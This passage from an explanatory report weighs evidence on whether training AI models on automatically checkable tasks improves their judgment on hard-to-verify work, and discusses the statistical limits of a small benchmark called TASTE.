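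OpenAI's finding is weak evidence against transfer. The employees' tasks are harder as well as less verifiable, so we would expect models to score lower on them even if transfer occurs. A model can also gain some of its judgment from training on mathematics and still be worse at judgment than at mathematics. Epoch AI's and Bridgewater's findings about the pace of improvement are more relevant to whether training on checkable work improves unchecked work. However, Bridgewater compared only a few models on six narrow tasks, and its finding predates the best models of late 2026.

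The evidence in favour is also hard to interpret, because companies train their models on rubrics and human preferences too, and don't publish exactly what they used. The improvement in designing evaluations may therefore come from training on similar work rather than from training on mathematics and code. To find out, researchers would have to train a model only on tasks that a program can check, then ask experts to compare its work on other tasks before and after the training.

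Judging by these results, some skill carries over, though probably less than one would expect from improvement on checkable tasks. A laboratory that relies on transfer still needs experts to measure how much occurs. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Testing takes far fewer judgments than training, but with 92 pairs, as in TASTE, a model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test would detect only large improvements.
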